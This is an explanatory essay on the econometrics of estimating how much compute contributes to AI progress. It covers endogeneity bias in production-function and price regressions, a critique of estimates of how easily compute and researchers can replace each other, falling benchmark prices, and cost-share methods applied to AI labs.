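Real data show a similar pattern. In a 1961 study of family farms in Israel, Mundlak found that the input elasticities added up to roughly 1 in an ordinary regression. When each farm had its own constant, the sum fell to roughly 0.8. De Loecker and Syverson (2021), in *An Industrial Organization Perspective on Productivity*, also report that more productive firms are larger in many industries, as the model predicts.

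The bias can go in opposite directions for different inputs. Felipe, McCombie and Mehta (2024), in *The Estimation of Production Functions with Monetary Values*, note that researchers generally find the estimated effect of labour too high and that of capital too low. This happens if firms can hire quickly when their productivity rises but need longer to build factories. The regression then attributes some of the higher productivity to labour. Because firms with more labour also tend to have more capital, overestimating the effect of labour leads the regression to underestimate that of capital.

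AI labs may differ from factories in which inputs they can adjust quickly. If a lab can rent more chips within weeks but needs months to recruit good researchers, a regression that includes both would overstate the effect of compute and understate the effect of staff.

### Regressing on prices

If a firm has to accept the market price, the price cannot respond to that firm's productivity, so an analyst can regress purchases on price. In the one-input model, the slope is −1/(1 − α), or about −1.11 when α is 0.1, and the analyst can recover the correct elasticity from it.

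With several inputs, economists often use a cost function, which gives the lowest cost of producing a given output at given input prices. As De Loecker and Syverson explain, it is found by minimising the firm's cost subject to the production function. The two functions are therefore dual, meaning that they contain the same information about the technology, at least for the input combinations that a cost-minimising firm would choose.

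Suppose that output is Y = A K^α L^β, where K is capital, L is labour and A is productivity. A firm that pays prices R for capital and W for labour has a minimum cost of

cost = constant × (Y/A)^(1/(α+β)) × R^(α/(α+β)) × W^(β/(α+β))

With α = 0.2 and β = 0.6, cost rises by 1.25 per cent when output rises by 1 per cent, by 0.25 per cent when the price of capital rises by 1 per cent, and by 0.75 per cent when the price of labour rises by 1 per cent. An analyst who estimates these three numbers can recover the production function, since 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 and 0.75/1.25 = 0.6.

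Paris and Caputo (2004), in *Efficient Estimates of a Model of Production and Cost*, credit Marc Nerlove's 1963 study of electricity-generating firms with the first use of duality to estimate a cost function. The industry mattered because a cost regression requires both output and prices to be exogenous. Mundlak warns that economists often overlook this condition for output, but he accepts Nerlove's study as an exception because customers' demand determined how much electricity the plants produced.

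If firms choose their output to maximise profit, a cost regression can fail completely. In the one-input model, such a firm always spends a fraction α of its revenue on the input. If all firms face the same output price, cost is proportional to output, so the analyst again concludes that the elasticity is 1.

Nerlove's assumption would suit an AI lab that has to meet an outside performance target, so that better methods reduce the compute it needs. Regressing performance on log compute would then give α · Var(y)/(Var(y) + Var(ω)), which is too low, but regressing log compute on performance would give the correct value of 1/α. Studies that track the compute needed to reach a given score implicitly make the same assumption. If labs instead aim for the best performance their methods and budgets allow, performance is endogenous too.

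Spending is a poor substitute for the quantity of an input. In the one-input model, log spending is log revenue plus a constant, so regressing output on spending gives an elasticity of 1 even when firms pay different prices. Felipe and colleagues find a related problem in simulated data on firms with two inputs. When they measure output and capital in money instead of physical units, the estimated elasticities move away from their true values and towards each input's share of income. AI researchers avoid this problem when they measure compute in FLOP rather than dollars.

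Price regressions also assume that firms respond to prices as the theory predicts. Mundlak points out that these regressions therefore cannot test whether firms in competitive markets maximise profit. If a lab buys chips to impress investors, or cannot buy as many as it wants at the quoted price, a regression based on prices gives a misleading estimate of its technology.

### Different answers from quantities and prices

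The best-known applications of cost functions came in the 1970s. In a 1975 study of US manufacturing, Berndt and Wood estimated how the cost shares of capital, labour, energy and materials depended on prices. Each input's share was

share of input i = aᵢ + Σⱼ γᵢⱼ ln pⱼ

where pⱼ is the price of input j and γᵢⱼ measures how that price affects the share of input i. These equations come from the translog cost function, a flexible formula that includes squares and products of log prices. According to Richmond (2000), in *Separability and Specification Tests*, Berndt and Wood assumed perfect competition and constant returns to scale. They estimated the equations by three-stage least squares, a method that uses instruments, so they did not have to treat the prices themselves as exogenous.

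Berndt and Wood tested whether economists could study capital and labour separately from energy and materials, and concluded that they could not. Richmond argues that their test may instead have shown that the translog formula was wrong.

The choice of formula can also make quantity and price regressions disagree. A Cobb-Douglas production function, such as A K^α L^β, has a cost function of the same general form, but a translog production function does not, so it describes a different technology from a translog cost function. *Duality theory and pitfalls in the specification of technologies* (Burgess, 1975) shows empirically that the choice between them matters. A disagreement caused by the choice of formula is not evidence of whether quantities or prices were endogenous.

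Lau, Yotopoulos and Lin avoided this ambiguity in studies of agriculture from the same decade. They estimated a Cobb-Douglas profit function, which gives the most profit a firm can make at given prices, and compared the elasticities it implied with those from direct estimates of the production function. Mundlak reports substantive differences between the two sets. A Cobb-Douglas profit function implies a Cobb-Douglas production function, so mismatched formulas cannot explain the differences. The quantities or the prices may have been endogenous, the farms may not have maximised profit, or the data may have contained errors.

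### Fixed supply

Prices are not exogenous when the data cover a whole market. One farmer can rent another field without affecting rents, but all farmers together cannot rent more land than exists. If new methods make land more productive, farmers bid up the rent until demand again equals supply.

The equations of the one-input model still apply, but x is now given and w adjusts:

w = ln α + ω − (1 − α)x

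Regressing output on quantity gives the right elasticity if the supply of the input is unrelated to productivity. Regressing quantity on price does not, because the price now depends on ω. The slope is

−(1 − α)Var(x)/((1 − α)²Var(x) + Var(ω))

An analyst who mistakes this for −1/(1 − α) gets

estimate = α − Var(ω)/((1 − α)Var(x))

This bias is the opposite of the one Marschak and Andrews described, so the estimate is too low. With equal variances, a true elasticity of 0.1 is estimated as −1.01. When productivity rises, the price goes up but purchases do not fall. The analyst concludes that buyers hardly respond to price, which in this model implies that extra units of the input are of little use.

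Mundlak finds signs of this problem in a 1974 study by Binswanger. Binswanger estimated a cost function from data on US states and assumed that farmers could get any amount of land at the going price. His results imply that a 1 per cent rise in the price of land reduces demand for it by only 0.34 per cent, compared with 0.85 per cent under a Cobb-Douglas function. Mundlak attributes the low figure to the limited supply of land.

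Fixed supply can also bias estimates of how easily firms replace one input with another. The usual measure is the elasticity of substitution, which is how strongly the ratio of two inputs responds to their relative price. Let q be the log ratio of compute to staff, p the log of their relative price, σ the elasticity of substitution and d a change in how useful compute is relative to staff. If the quantities are fixed, the relative price is

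p = d − q/σ

Regressing q on p then gives an estimated elasticity of

σ · Var(q)/(Var(q) + σ²Var(d))

An analyst would estimate a true elasticity of 1.5 as 0.46 if q and d have the same variance. Economists call inputs substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, so the analyst would mistake substitutes for complements. Attempts to estimate the elasticity from the prices of compute and labour could make this error.

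Scarcity can also hide technical progress. Economists often weight each input's growth by its price when calculating how much output growth the inputs explain. In Mundlak's example, a new technique uses more capital per worker in an economy where capital is scarce, which raises the price of capital. Later additions to capital then get a larger weight and explain more of the growth in output, so measured technical progress is smaller than it would be if firms could buy all the capital they wanted at the old price. If better AI methods raise the price of scarce chips, this kind of accounting could attribute some of the gains from those methods to compute.

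### Mundlak's defence of the production function

In *Production Function Estimation: Reviving the Primal* (1996), Mundlak argued that economists had abandoned quantity-based estimates too readily. Paris and Caputo quote his main claim, that price-based estimates ignore some of the available information and can therefore be much less precise.

Mundlak's later survey explains why. Firms buy different amounts of an input because they face different prices, have different expectations, or make mistakes. All of this variation helps to show how output depends on the input, provided it is unrelated to productivity. Even a firm that bought far too much shows what happens to output at that quantity. A price regression uses only the variation that prices cause. If prices account for a tenth of the useful variation, the regression needs about ten times as many observations to be as precise as one that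 uses all of it.

Prices may not vary much, since firms in a competitive market should all pay the same prices. In the agricultural studies that Mundlak surveys, prices explained less of the change in inputs than output or the time trend did. Most of the estimated functions also violated conditions that must hold if firms minimise cost or maximise profit.

But more information does not help if much of it is biased. Mundlak's preferred method compares each firm with itself over time, so, like the developer constants of Mertens and colleagues, it removes only the differences in productivity that stay constant. Griliches and Mairesse conclude in *Production Functions* that economists who tried to escape the bias ended up with "thinner and thinner slices of data", which made other problems worse. The same criticism applies to the AI estimates that take the effect of compute from a few model families.

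Paris and Caputo consider the dispute moot because estimating the quantity and price equations together is the most precise approach. They point out that Mundlak assumes the analyst measures input quantities without error, whereas McElroy, who worked on cost functions, assumes this of prices and output. In simulations based on data from 84 firms, their joint method gave more precise estimates than either approach alone. AI data probably contain errors of both kinds, since outsiders have to estimate some models' training compute and labs may not pay list prices for chips. The joint method still assumes that firms take prices as given and minimise cost.

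### Firms that commit before they know

Quantities can be exogenous even for a single firm if it chooses them before it learns how productive it will be. In *Specification and Estimation of Cobb-Douglas Production Function Models*, Zellner, Kmenta and Dreze (1966) assumed that profits are partly random and that firms maximise expected profit. A farmer, for example, decides how much to sow before knowing the weather. A good summer raises the harvest but cannot change the amount of seed, so the weather does not bias a regression of the harvest on seed.

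In *Consequences of Alternative Specifications in Estimation of Cobb-Douglas Production Functions*, Hoch and Mundlak (1965) similarly say that the right method depends on whether productivity shocks are "transmitted to inputs", meaning that firms adjust their inputs in response.

Most firms know something about their productivity in advance. Let m be the part of ω that the firm knows when it chooses its inputs. The estimate becomes

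estimate = α + (1 − α) · Var(m)/(Var(m) + Var(w))

The estimate is correct if the firm knows nothing, but if it knows everything, the bias is as large as in the model based on Marschak and Andrews.

Productivity changes slowly, so firms can predict much of it. According to De Loecker and Syverson, a typical firm's productivity has a correlation of about 0.7 to 0.8 from one year to the next, so last year's figure predicts roughly half to two-thirds of the variance. With α = 0.1 and equal variances of productivity and log price, data from firms that commit to their inputs a year ahead would give an estimate of 0.40 to 0.45. That is lower than 0.55 but still far above the true value of 0.1.

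An AI lab that orders chips a year ahead does not know which methods it will have when they arrive, but it does know how good its researchers are and how its last models compared with those of rivals. When it later divides the chips among training runs, it may also have tested its new methods in smaller experiments. Its total stock of chips may therefore be closer to exogenous than the compute used for any particular model. Luck in the final run is most like the weather for a farmer, who must choose inputs before knowing it, although a lab can still stop a disappointing run or extend a promising one.

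Even when labs commit early, their decisions about which models to release can bias the estimate. A lab might release a large model that turned out worse than expected, but not a small one. Among released models, the large ones would then have had worse luck on average than the small ones, so a regression would understate the effect of compute. De Loecker and Syverson name this kind of selection and the bias from firms' choice of inputs as the two well-known problems in measuring firms' productivity.

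### A small lab, a large buyer and the whole AI sector

A small lab that rents chips from a cloud provider fits the standard model of a firm that takes prices as given. The price is exogenous for that lab, but its training compute is not. A price regression is still impractical, because small labs that rent chips at the same time probably pay similar prices. Price changes over time do not help much either, because methods improve over the same period. If a provider offers discounts to labs it considers promising, even the price is endogenous.

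When all labs pay the same price, the one-input model implies the largest possible bias, with an estimate of 1. But labs also train models of different sizes for other reasons, such as serving different customers. The remaining bias depends on how much more compute labs use when their methods improve. If the elasticity of a model's revenue with respect to its effective compute is α, a profit-maximising lab uses α/(1 − α) per cent more compute when its methods become 1 per cent more efficient. At α = 0.1, a lab whose methods are twice as efficient uses only about 8 per cent more compute.

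Under Whitfill's formula, a true rate of progress of threefold a year would be estimated as 2.6-fold, given the same growth and spread of compute as in the earlier examples and the spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found within developers. At α = 0.5, a lab with methods that are twice as good uses twice the compute, and the estimate falls to 1.3-fold. The value of α depends on how much more customers pay for better models, so it cannot be derived from a scaling law. The calculation also assumes that all other differences in size are unrelated to the quality of methods. It would understate the error if, for example, investors gave more money to labs with better methods.

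For a very large buyer, neither compute nor its price is exogenous. Jaumandreu (2024), in *Robust Production Function Estimation when there is Market Power*, shows that a firm with power over the price of an input makes its decisions as if the price were higher than the one it pays. If a lab's order raises the price of all the chips it buys, the last chip costs the lab more than the quoted price. Suppose that the log price is

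w = s + φx

where s is the part of the price that the lab cannot influence and φ is the percentage by which the price rises when the lab buys 1 per cent more. The lab then chooses

x = (ω − s + constant)/(1 − α + φ)

Better methods therefore raise the lab's purchases, and its purchases raise the price. This biases the two regressions in opposite directions. The table compares this case with the earlier ones for a true elasticity of 0.1. In each case, productivity has the same variance as the other source of variation in x, which is the price for a small firm, s for a large buyer, and the supply itself when supply is fixed.

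| Situation | Estimate from regressing output on quantity | Estimate from regressing quantity on price |
|---|---|---|
| Small firm that knows its productivity | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Small firm that commits before it knows anything about its productivity | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Large buyer (φ = 0.5) | 0.80 | −1.65 |
| Whole industry with fixed supply | 0.10 | −1.01 |

The quantity regression does even worse for a large buyer than for a small firm. Buying more raises the price the large buyer pays, which discourages it from adjusting its purchases, so the analyst attributes the same difference in productivity to a smaller difference in quantity. A contract fixing the price and quantity years ahead would reduce the problem only to the extent that the lab could not foresee how good its methods would be.

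If chip factories are already running at full capacity, the AI sector as a whole cannot get more chips this year, however much its methods improve. An unexpected improvement raises the price of chips instead. In the short run, it is therefore reasonable to treat the sector's total compute as given and the price as endogenous. Over several years, chipmakers can build more factories if they expect AI to become more valuable, so total compute becomes endogenous too.

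Even if the total number of chips is fixed in the short run, the amount of training compute can change. Labs can move chips from experiments or from serving customers to training if a new method makes larger runs worthwhile. The division of chips between labs can also change. Labs with better methods may be able to outbid the others, which reduces the other labs' supply by the same amount.

The published regressions compare models from different labs or different models from the same lab, so their results depend on how labs obtain and divide up compute. An analyst who used only the sector's total compute would avoid that problem but could not separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, since compute has grown as methods have improved.

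## What do estimates based on the prices of compute and labour find?

If labs decide how much compute and labour to use based on their prices, those prices could help estimate how easily one can replace the other in research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried this with data on four AI labs. Compute and labour are strong substitutes in one version of their model and strong complements in the other. Neither result is reliable, because the data are rough and the prices may not be exogenous.

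Other researchers measure progress by the fall in the price of achieving a given benchmark score. They don't need to know how much compute went into training, but prices also reflect hardware costs and profit margins.

### A regression on wages and compute prices

Whitfill and Wu want to know whether AI systems that can do researchers' work could speed up AI progress without more chips. This depends on how easily labour can replace experiments. Let K be a lab's experimental compute and H its number of employees. The lab's research effort is

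F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)H^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where γ sets the weight of compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The lab decides how much research effort it wants and then chooses the cheapest combination of K and H that provides it. With a wage w and a price r per unit of compute, the cheapest combination satisfies

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

so the slope of a regression of log compute per employee on the log price ratio is σ. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. If σ is 2, the lab uses 100 times as much compute per employee, and its spending on compute rises tenfold relative to its wage bill. If σ is 0.5, compute per employee rises only 3.2-fold, and relative spending on compute falls by two-thirds.

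The equation contains neither research output nor the quality of the lab's methods. A lab with better methods may want more research effort, but in this model it would increase K and H in the same proportion. This is the equation's main advantage over regressions on quantities. The estimate is still biased if better methods make compute more useful relative to staff, or if they change the prices.

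The data run to 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek. These ranges add up to 25 firm-years, but the main regressions have 27 observations. The regressions give each lab its own constant. The estimated σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data.

### Training compute on both sides

As frontier models grow, a useful experiment may need more compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore also try a version in which research depends on the number of experiments near the frontier, which they take to be proportional to K/T, where T is the lab's training compute. The equation becomes

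ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln T + constant

and the estimate of σ drops to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.42.

A negative σ is impossible in the model, because a lab that minimises its costs would not use more compute per employee when compute becomes more expensive relative to wages. But the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would make compute and labour perfect complements, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

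The two versions differ because compute became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. Labs spent a growing share of their budgets on compute as its price fell relative to wages, which suggests that compute and labour are substitutes. But training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell, so each frontier experiment cost more. Labs still spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, which suggests that compute and labour are complements.

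The second result also depends on how Whitfill and Wu estimated experimental compute. They had one data point, a news report that OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 was a third of its spending on training compute, so they set K to T/3 for every lab and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments made up about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which implies a ratio of K to T of nine instead of one-third.

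Because K equals T/3, log training compute appears on both sides of the second equation, and subtracting it leaves only log headcount on the left. The estimate of −0.10 therefore contains no separate information about experimental compute. It means that, at a given level of training compute, labs had about 0.10 per cent more employees when the ratio of wages to compute prices was 1 per cent higher.

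This also helps to explain why the regression accounts for 98 per cent of the variation in compute per employee. If headcount were unrelated to both training compute and prices, and the variance of log training compute were 25 times that of log headcount, training compute alone would explain 96 per cent of the variance in log compute per employee.

Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant and that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. They also argue that, if the first version were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not change the price coefficient. But the coefficient would probably change even then, because they calculated the outcome from training compute. Labs also choose how much training compute to use, and may train larger models because compute has become cheaper, so holding it constant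 removes part of the response to prices that the regression is meant to measure.

### How reliable are the data and prices?

The first version gives less stable results than the second:

| Sample or method | Observations | σ, compute version | σ, experiments version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| From 2020 | 16 | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
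| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The standard errors in brackets allow for errors in the data, except in the last row. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results. But with the different calculation of compute prices, the first estimate falls below 1, which would make compute and staff complements in both versions.

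The wage data are best for DeepMind, whose financial statements cover 2014 to 2023, while OpenAI's cover only 2016 to 2018. Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps with job advertisements, salary websites and news reports, using the pay of research scientists at a particular grade. Their headcounts include operations and product staff. For compute, they used cloud rental prices, although labs also buy chips, and guessed which chips each lab had each year.

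Those rental prices leave out bulk discounts. Suppose the true σ is 1.5 and a lab pays about 7 per cent less per unit each time it doubles its purchases. If headcount stayed the same, a fall in the list price would lead the lab to buy more compute, which would earn it a further discount and lead it to buy more still. An analyst who saw only list prices would estimate σ at about 1.8.

Prices may also respond to the labs. Nvidia has a very large share of the market for AI chips, so it can charge more when better methods make compute more valuable. Compute use and its price then rise together, which makes the estimate of σ too small. Competition for researchers can have the opposite effect. If researchers learn to make better use of compute, labs will give each of them more of it and also bid up their pay. In the regression, this would look like labs replacing expensive staff with compute.

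Whitfill and Wu tried to address this by using local wages for skilled workers as an instrument. They argue that local wages affect what a lab must pay its researchers but do not directly affect how it does research. The results hardly changed. However, the instrument does not correct errors in compute prices, and it may mostly reflect a shared trend. The regressions do not include a separate constant for each year, and compute per employee, local wages and the ratio of wages to compute prices probably all rose over the decade. Anything else that led labs to use more compute over time, such as easier access to investors' money, could be mistaken for a response to prices.

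One reader of an earlier version calculated that the method implied OpenAI's experimental compute for 2023 and 2024 cost about $30 million in total, when OpenAI had spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone. The reply was that the estimate of σ would still be correct if the size of the underestimate were unrelated to relative prices. That is a demanding condition, because the price ratio has a strong trend. If the underestimate grew by 1 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in the price ratio, the estimated σ would be too low by 1. Another reader doubted that labs balance their spending on compute and staff as the model assumes.

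Actual spending figures would help. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But these totals do not show how much went to experiments.

Another possibility raised in the discussion is that better algorithms make experiments cheaper. If so, the effective price of compute has fallen faster than the rental price, and the first version overstates σ. For example, if compute gets 30 per cent cheaper relative to wages each year, and algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months, as estimated in the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, an estimate of 2.58 would fall to about 1.4. But that estimate of algorithmic progress assumes that training compute is exogenous, which is the assumption price data were supposed to avoid.

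### The falling price of a benchmark score

Prices can also measure progress directly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI study of the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75 per cent on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

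This method needs only scores and the cost of running the models, so it can include models whose training compute is secret. It also doesn't require an estimate of how much training compute improves performance.

Other price measures fall much more slowly. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, divides the token prices of frontier models by the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This adjusted price falls by 38.5 per cent a year, compared with 24.5 per cent for token prices alone.

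The size of this adjustment is doubtful because the zero point of the index is arbitrary. GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 130, so GPT-5 counts as 15 per cent better. If Epoch AI had subtracted 100 from every score, GPT-5 would count as 67 per cent better. The reported adjustment also seems too large for the stated method. It implies that scores rose by about 23 per cent a year, but the paper reports a rise of 8 to 15 points a year, which would be at most about 12 per cent.

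Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, avoids the zero-point problem by regressing log token prices on a capability score and the month. This hedonic index, which estimates the price change at constant quality, falls by about 40 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 10 to 59 per cent. Existing models' prices fell by only 7 per cent a year, so nearly all of the decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices.

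Zhu's result therefore depends on how much capability adds to the price of a model, much as scaling-law estimates depend on how much compute adds to performance. The capability scores contain errors, and the estimated yearly decline ranges from 40 to 59 per cent depending on how Zhu treats those errors. Treating the scores as exact gives 59 per cent, and Zhu's main correction gives 53 per cent. Excluding six benchmarks with signs of possible contamination (test questions leaking into training data) lowers the range to 29 to 32 per cent.

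| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a given score | Since 2023 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress* | Cost of a given score among models with the best combinations of price and score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Bontadini and colleagues | Frontier models' token prices divided by capability | March 2023 to March 2026 | 1.6-fold |
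| Zhu | Listed token prices at constant capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

The gap exists partly because token prices do not show how many tokens a model needs to answer a question. Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted price per completed task fell at all, but the per-task data cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so they cannot be used to test Epoch AI's estimate.

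Price regressions also have to treat some variable as given. Gundlach and colleagues regress the log price of running a benchmark on the score and the date, and find that the price of a given GPQA Diamond score falls 5.3-fold a year. They also regress the score on price and date, and find that a year adds 0.68 to the log-odds of a right answer, while a tenfold higher price adds 0.57. These coefficients imply that the price of a given score falls by a factor of 10^(0.68/0.57), or about 16, each year. For competition mathematics, the two regressions imply annual price falls of 12-fold and 29-fold, respectively. The results differ because developers choose price and performance together, and neither predicts the other perfectly.

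### What else changes the price

The price of an answer is the number of operations needed to produce it, times the cost of each operation, times the seller's markup. Better methods can reduce the number of operations. Cheaper chips reduce the cost of each one, and competition reduces the markup.

Roodman and Bye find that the price of a given score falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze prices within six weeks in 2026. Prices can also be below cost if investors subsidise users. If chips get 30 per cent cheaper and markups halve in a year, a 13-fold fall in price leaves only a 4.6-fold improvement to explain.

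To remove the effect of markups, Gundlach and colleagues look at models with downloadable weights, which any cloud company can offer. Among those with the best combinations of price and score, the price of a given score falls about 4.6-fold a year. After subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware, they attribute a roughly threefold yearly fall to better algorithms. But this result depends on which models they include, because with all the downloadable models in their GPQA Diamond data, the adjusted price rises slightly, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall.

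Even prices adjusted perfectly for hardware and markups would measure the efficiency of running models, not of training them. The scaling law of Besiroglu and colleagues implies that a model half the size of Chinchilla could reach the same loss with about 2.6 times as much training data. Training it would take 30 per cent more compute, but generating each answer would take half as much. The price of a given level of performance would fall even though the training method had not improved. To work out how much of a fall in price came from better methods and how much from extra training compute, researchers would again need to estimate the effect of training compute.

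## Do AI labs set budgets as competitive firms do?

AI labs differ from the textbook competitive firm in ways that affect estimates of what compute contributes. For a textbook firm, economists can infer how much an input adds to output from its share of spending, without running a regression. Some researchers have applied this method to AI because it does not require compute to be exogenous, but it assumes that labs can buy as much of each input as they want at the going price, and often they cannot. Labs also get much of their money from investors, who tend to favour labs that have already done well, so a lab's compute may depend on how good its methods are.

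### From spending to elasticities

Suppose that a lab produces research effort F from compute K, which costs r per unit, and staff L, who each earn a wage w. The lab wants to reach a given F as cheaply as possible. If the last dollar spent on compute added more research than the last dollar spent on staff, the lab could save money by buying more compute and employing fewer people. At the cheapest combination, therefore,

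r = m · ∂F/∂K and w = m · ∂F/∂L

Here ∂F/∂K is the research effort that one more unit of compute adds, ∂F/∂L is the same for staff, and m is the cost of one more unit of research effort. Multiplying the first equation by K and the second by L gives

rK = mF · ε_K and wL = mF · ε_L

where ε_K and ε_L are the elasticities of research effort with respect to compute and staff. Compute's cost share, the fraction of total spending that goes to it, is then

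rK/(rK + wL) = ε_K/(ε_K + ε_L)

If doubling both compute and staff doubles research effort, their elasticities add up to 1, and compute's elasticity equals its share of costs. A lab that spends $70 million on compute and $30 million on staff would then have a compute elasticity of 0.7, so 10 per cent more compute would raise its research effort by about 7 per cent.

If better methods make compute and staff more productive in the same proportion, the quality of the lab's methods cancels out, as it does in Whitfill and Wu's equation.

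The rule requires that the firm can adjust the input freely within the period and that it takes the input's price as given (Fernald, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025, *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups*). An analyst who uses shares of revenue instead of cost must also know the firm's markup, the ratio of its selling price to the cost of producing one more unit, because the elasticity is then the revenue share multiplied by the markup.

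### Who relies on the rule

Douglas and Verstyuk used revenue shares to get their compute elasticity of 0.20. In US accounts for 2017, payroll made up about 80 per cent of value added (revenue minus purchased goods and services) in scientific research and development services. They assigned the other 20 per cent to computing capital. For the US economy as a whole, the share left after payroll is 45 per cent. They used this method rather than a regression to avoid the bias that Marschak and Andrews had described, but it required them to assume competitive markets for capital and labour.

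The remainder includes all costs except payroll, such as energy, so Douglas and Verstyuk say 0.20 could be an upper bound. It also includes profits. If research firms charge 10 per cent more than their marginal cost, the elasticity of labour is 0.88 and that of compute is only 0.12.

With an elasticity of 0.20, their formula explains between 66 and 93 per cent of the variation in six measures of AI output, including papers, patents and benchmark results. This fit does not confirm the elasticity, because they had no figures for the computing power used specifically for AI. Their broadest benchmark index doubles every 2.5 to 3 years. With staff held constant, an elasticity of 0.2 implies that the index doubles every 2.5 years if compute doubles every six months, as one study found for the training compute of notable models. An elasticity of 0.8 gives the same result if compute doubles every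 two years, which is roughly the pace of computing in general.

AI labs divide their spending very differently from the research industry in those accounts. Epoch AI collected figures for three labs. Anthropic's come from press reports of its projections, and those for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) come from their stock-market listing documents.

| Company and period | Revenue ($ million) | R&D compute ($ million) | Staff ($ million) | Compute's share of R&D compute and staff |
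|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,500 | 4,100 | At most 2,900 | At least 59% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 53 | 142 | 48 | 75% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 27 | 183 | 72 | 72% |

The staff figures include people who do no research, so compute's share of research spending is probably higher. Taken at face value, these shares imply a compute elasticity of 0.6 or more, at least three times Douglas and Verstyuk's figure. With an elasticity of 0.7, the inputs in the earlier example would account for 8.5 percentage points of growth instead of 6. Output grew by only 8 per cent, so productivity would appear to have fallen rather than risen.

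Cunningham and colleagues use cost shares to measure the growth of research effort. They weight the growth of each input by its share of spending:

growth of research effort = Σ (share of input i × growth of input i)

The weights hardly matter in their current calculation, because they assume that staff and experimental compute both grow about threefold a year. The weights become important when inputs grow at different rates. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 OpenAI report that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If the use of these models grew 100-fold in that time while other inputs grew threefold a year, research effort would have grown 1.8-fold over the six months if the models had a weight of 1 per cent, and 2.6-fold if they had a weight of 10 per cent.

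Cunningham and colleagues accept that labs may not minimise costs exactly, but argue that cost shares are still informative because they "reflect the firm's own belief about marginal products". This is reasonable if a lab misjudges what compute is worth but can buy as much as it thinks best. If it cannot get the chips it wants, its spending also depends on how many chips suppliers delivered.

Tadepalli makes the weaker assumption that a developer divides a fixed stock of compute and a fixed number of researchers among tasks to produce the most research. That could be true even if the developer had bought too many or too few chips.

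### Scarce chips and costly hiring

When a firm cannot buy freely, Fernald and colleagues replace the market price with a shadow price, which is what one more unit actually costs the firm or is worth to it. Cost shares equal elasticities only if the analyst uses shadow prices.

The shadow price of chips is probably above their market price. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 describes a persistent shortage of compute, with customers wanting more than the company can supply. When Anthropic runs short, it buys extra capacity at short notice, typically at a higher price per unit. An additional chip is therefore worth more to Anthropic than the average price it pays, and compute's cost share understates its elasticity.

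Rapid hiring has the opposite effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. At that pace, experienced researchers spend much of their time interviewing and training new ones, and payroll figures do not record that time as a hiring cost. The shadow wage therefore exceeds the actual wage, and compute's cost share overstates its elasticity.

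The table shows how large these effects could be for a lab that spends 70 per cent of its research budget on compute.

| Situation | Compute elasticity |
|---|---|
| The lab can buy and hire freely | 0.70 |
| One more chip is worth twice its price | 0.82 |
| One more researcher really costs twice the wage | 0.54 |
| Both | 0.70 |

Long contracts also make a lab's current compute spending depend on its past forecasts. Anthropic links its recent results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. Its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, because demand grew much faster than the compute it had ordered. If Anthropic had foreseen this demand, it would probably have ordered more, so its compute bill for 2026 partly reflects what it expected in 2025.

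Labs also grow in steps. Anthropic expected the full capacity from one supplier, SpaceXAI, in December 2026, and the first chips from another, AMD, in 2027. If a lab pays for the chips for a much larger model before hiring the people to use them, compute's share of its spending is unusually high that year and falls once hiring catches up. An average over a whole generation of models would be more reliable than a figure for a single year.

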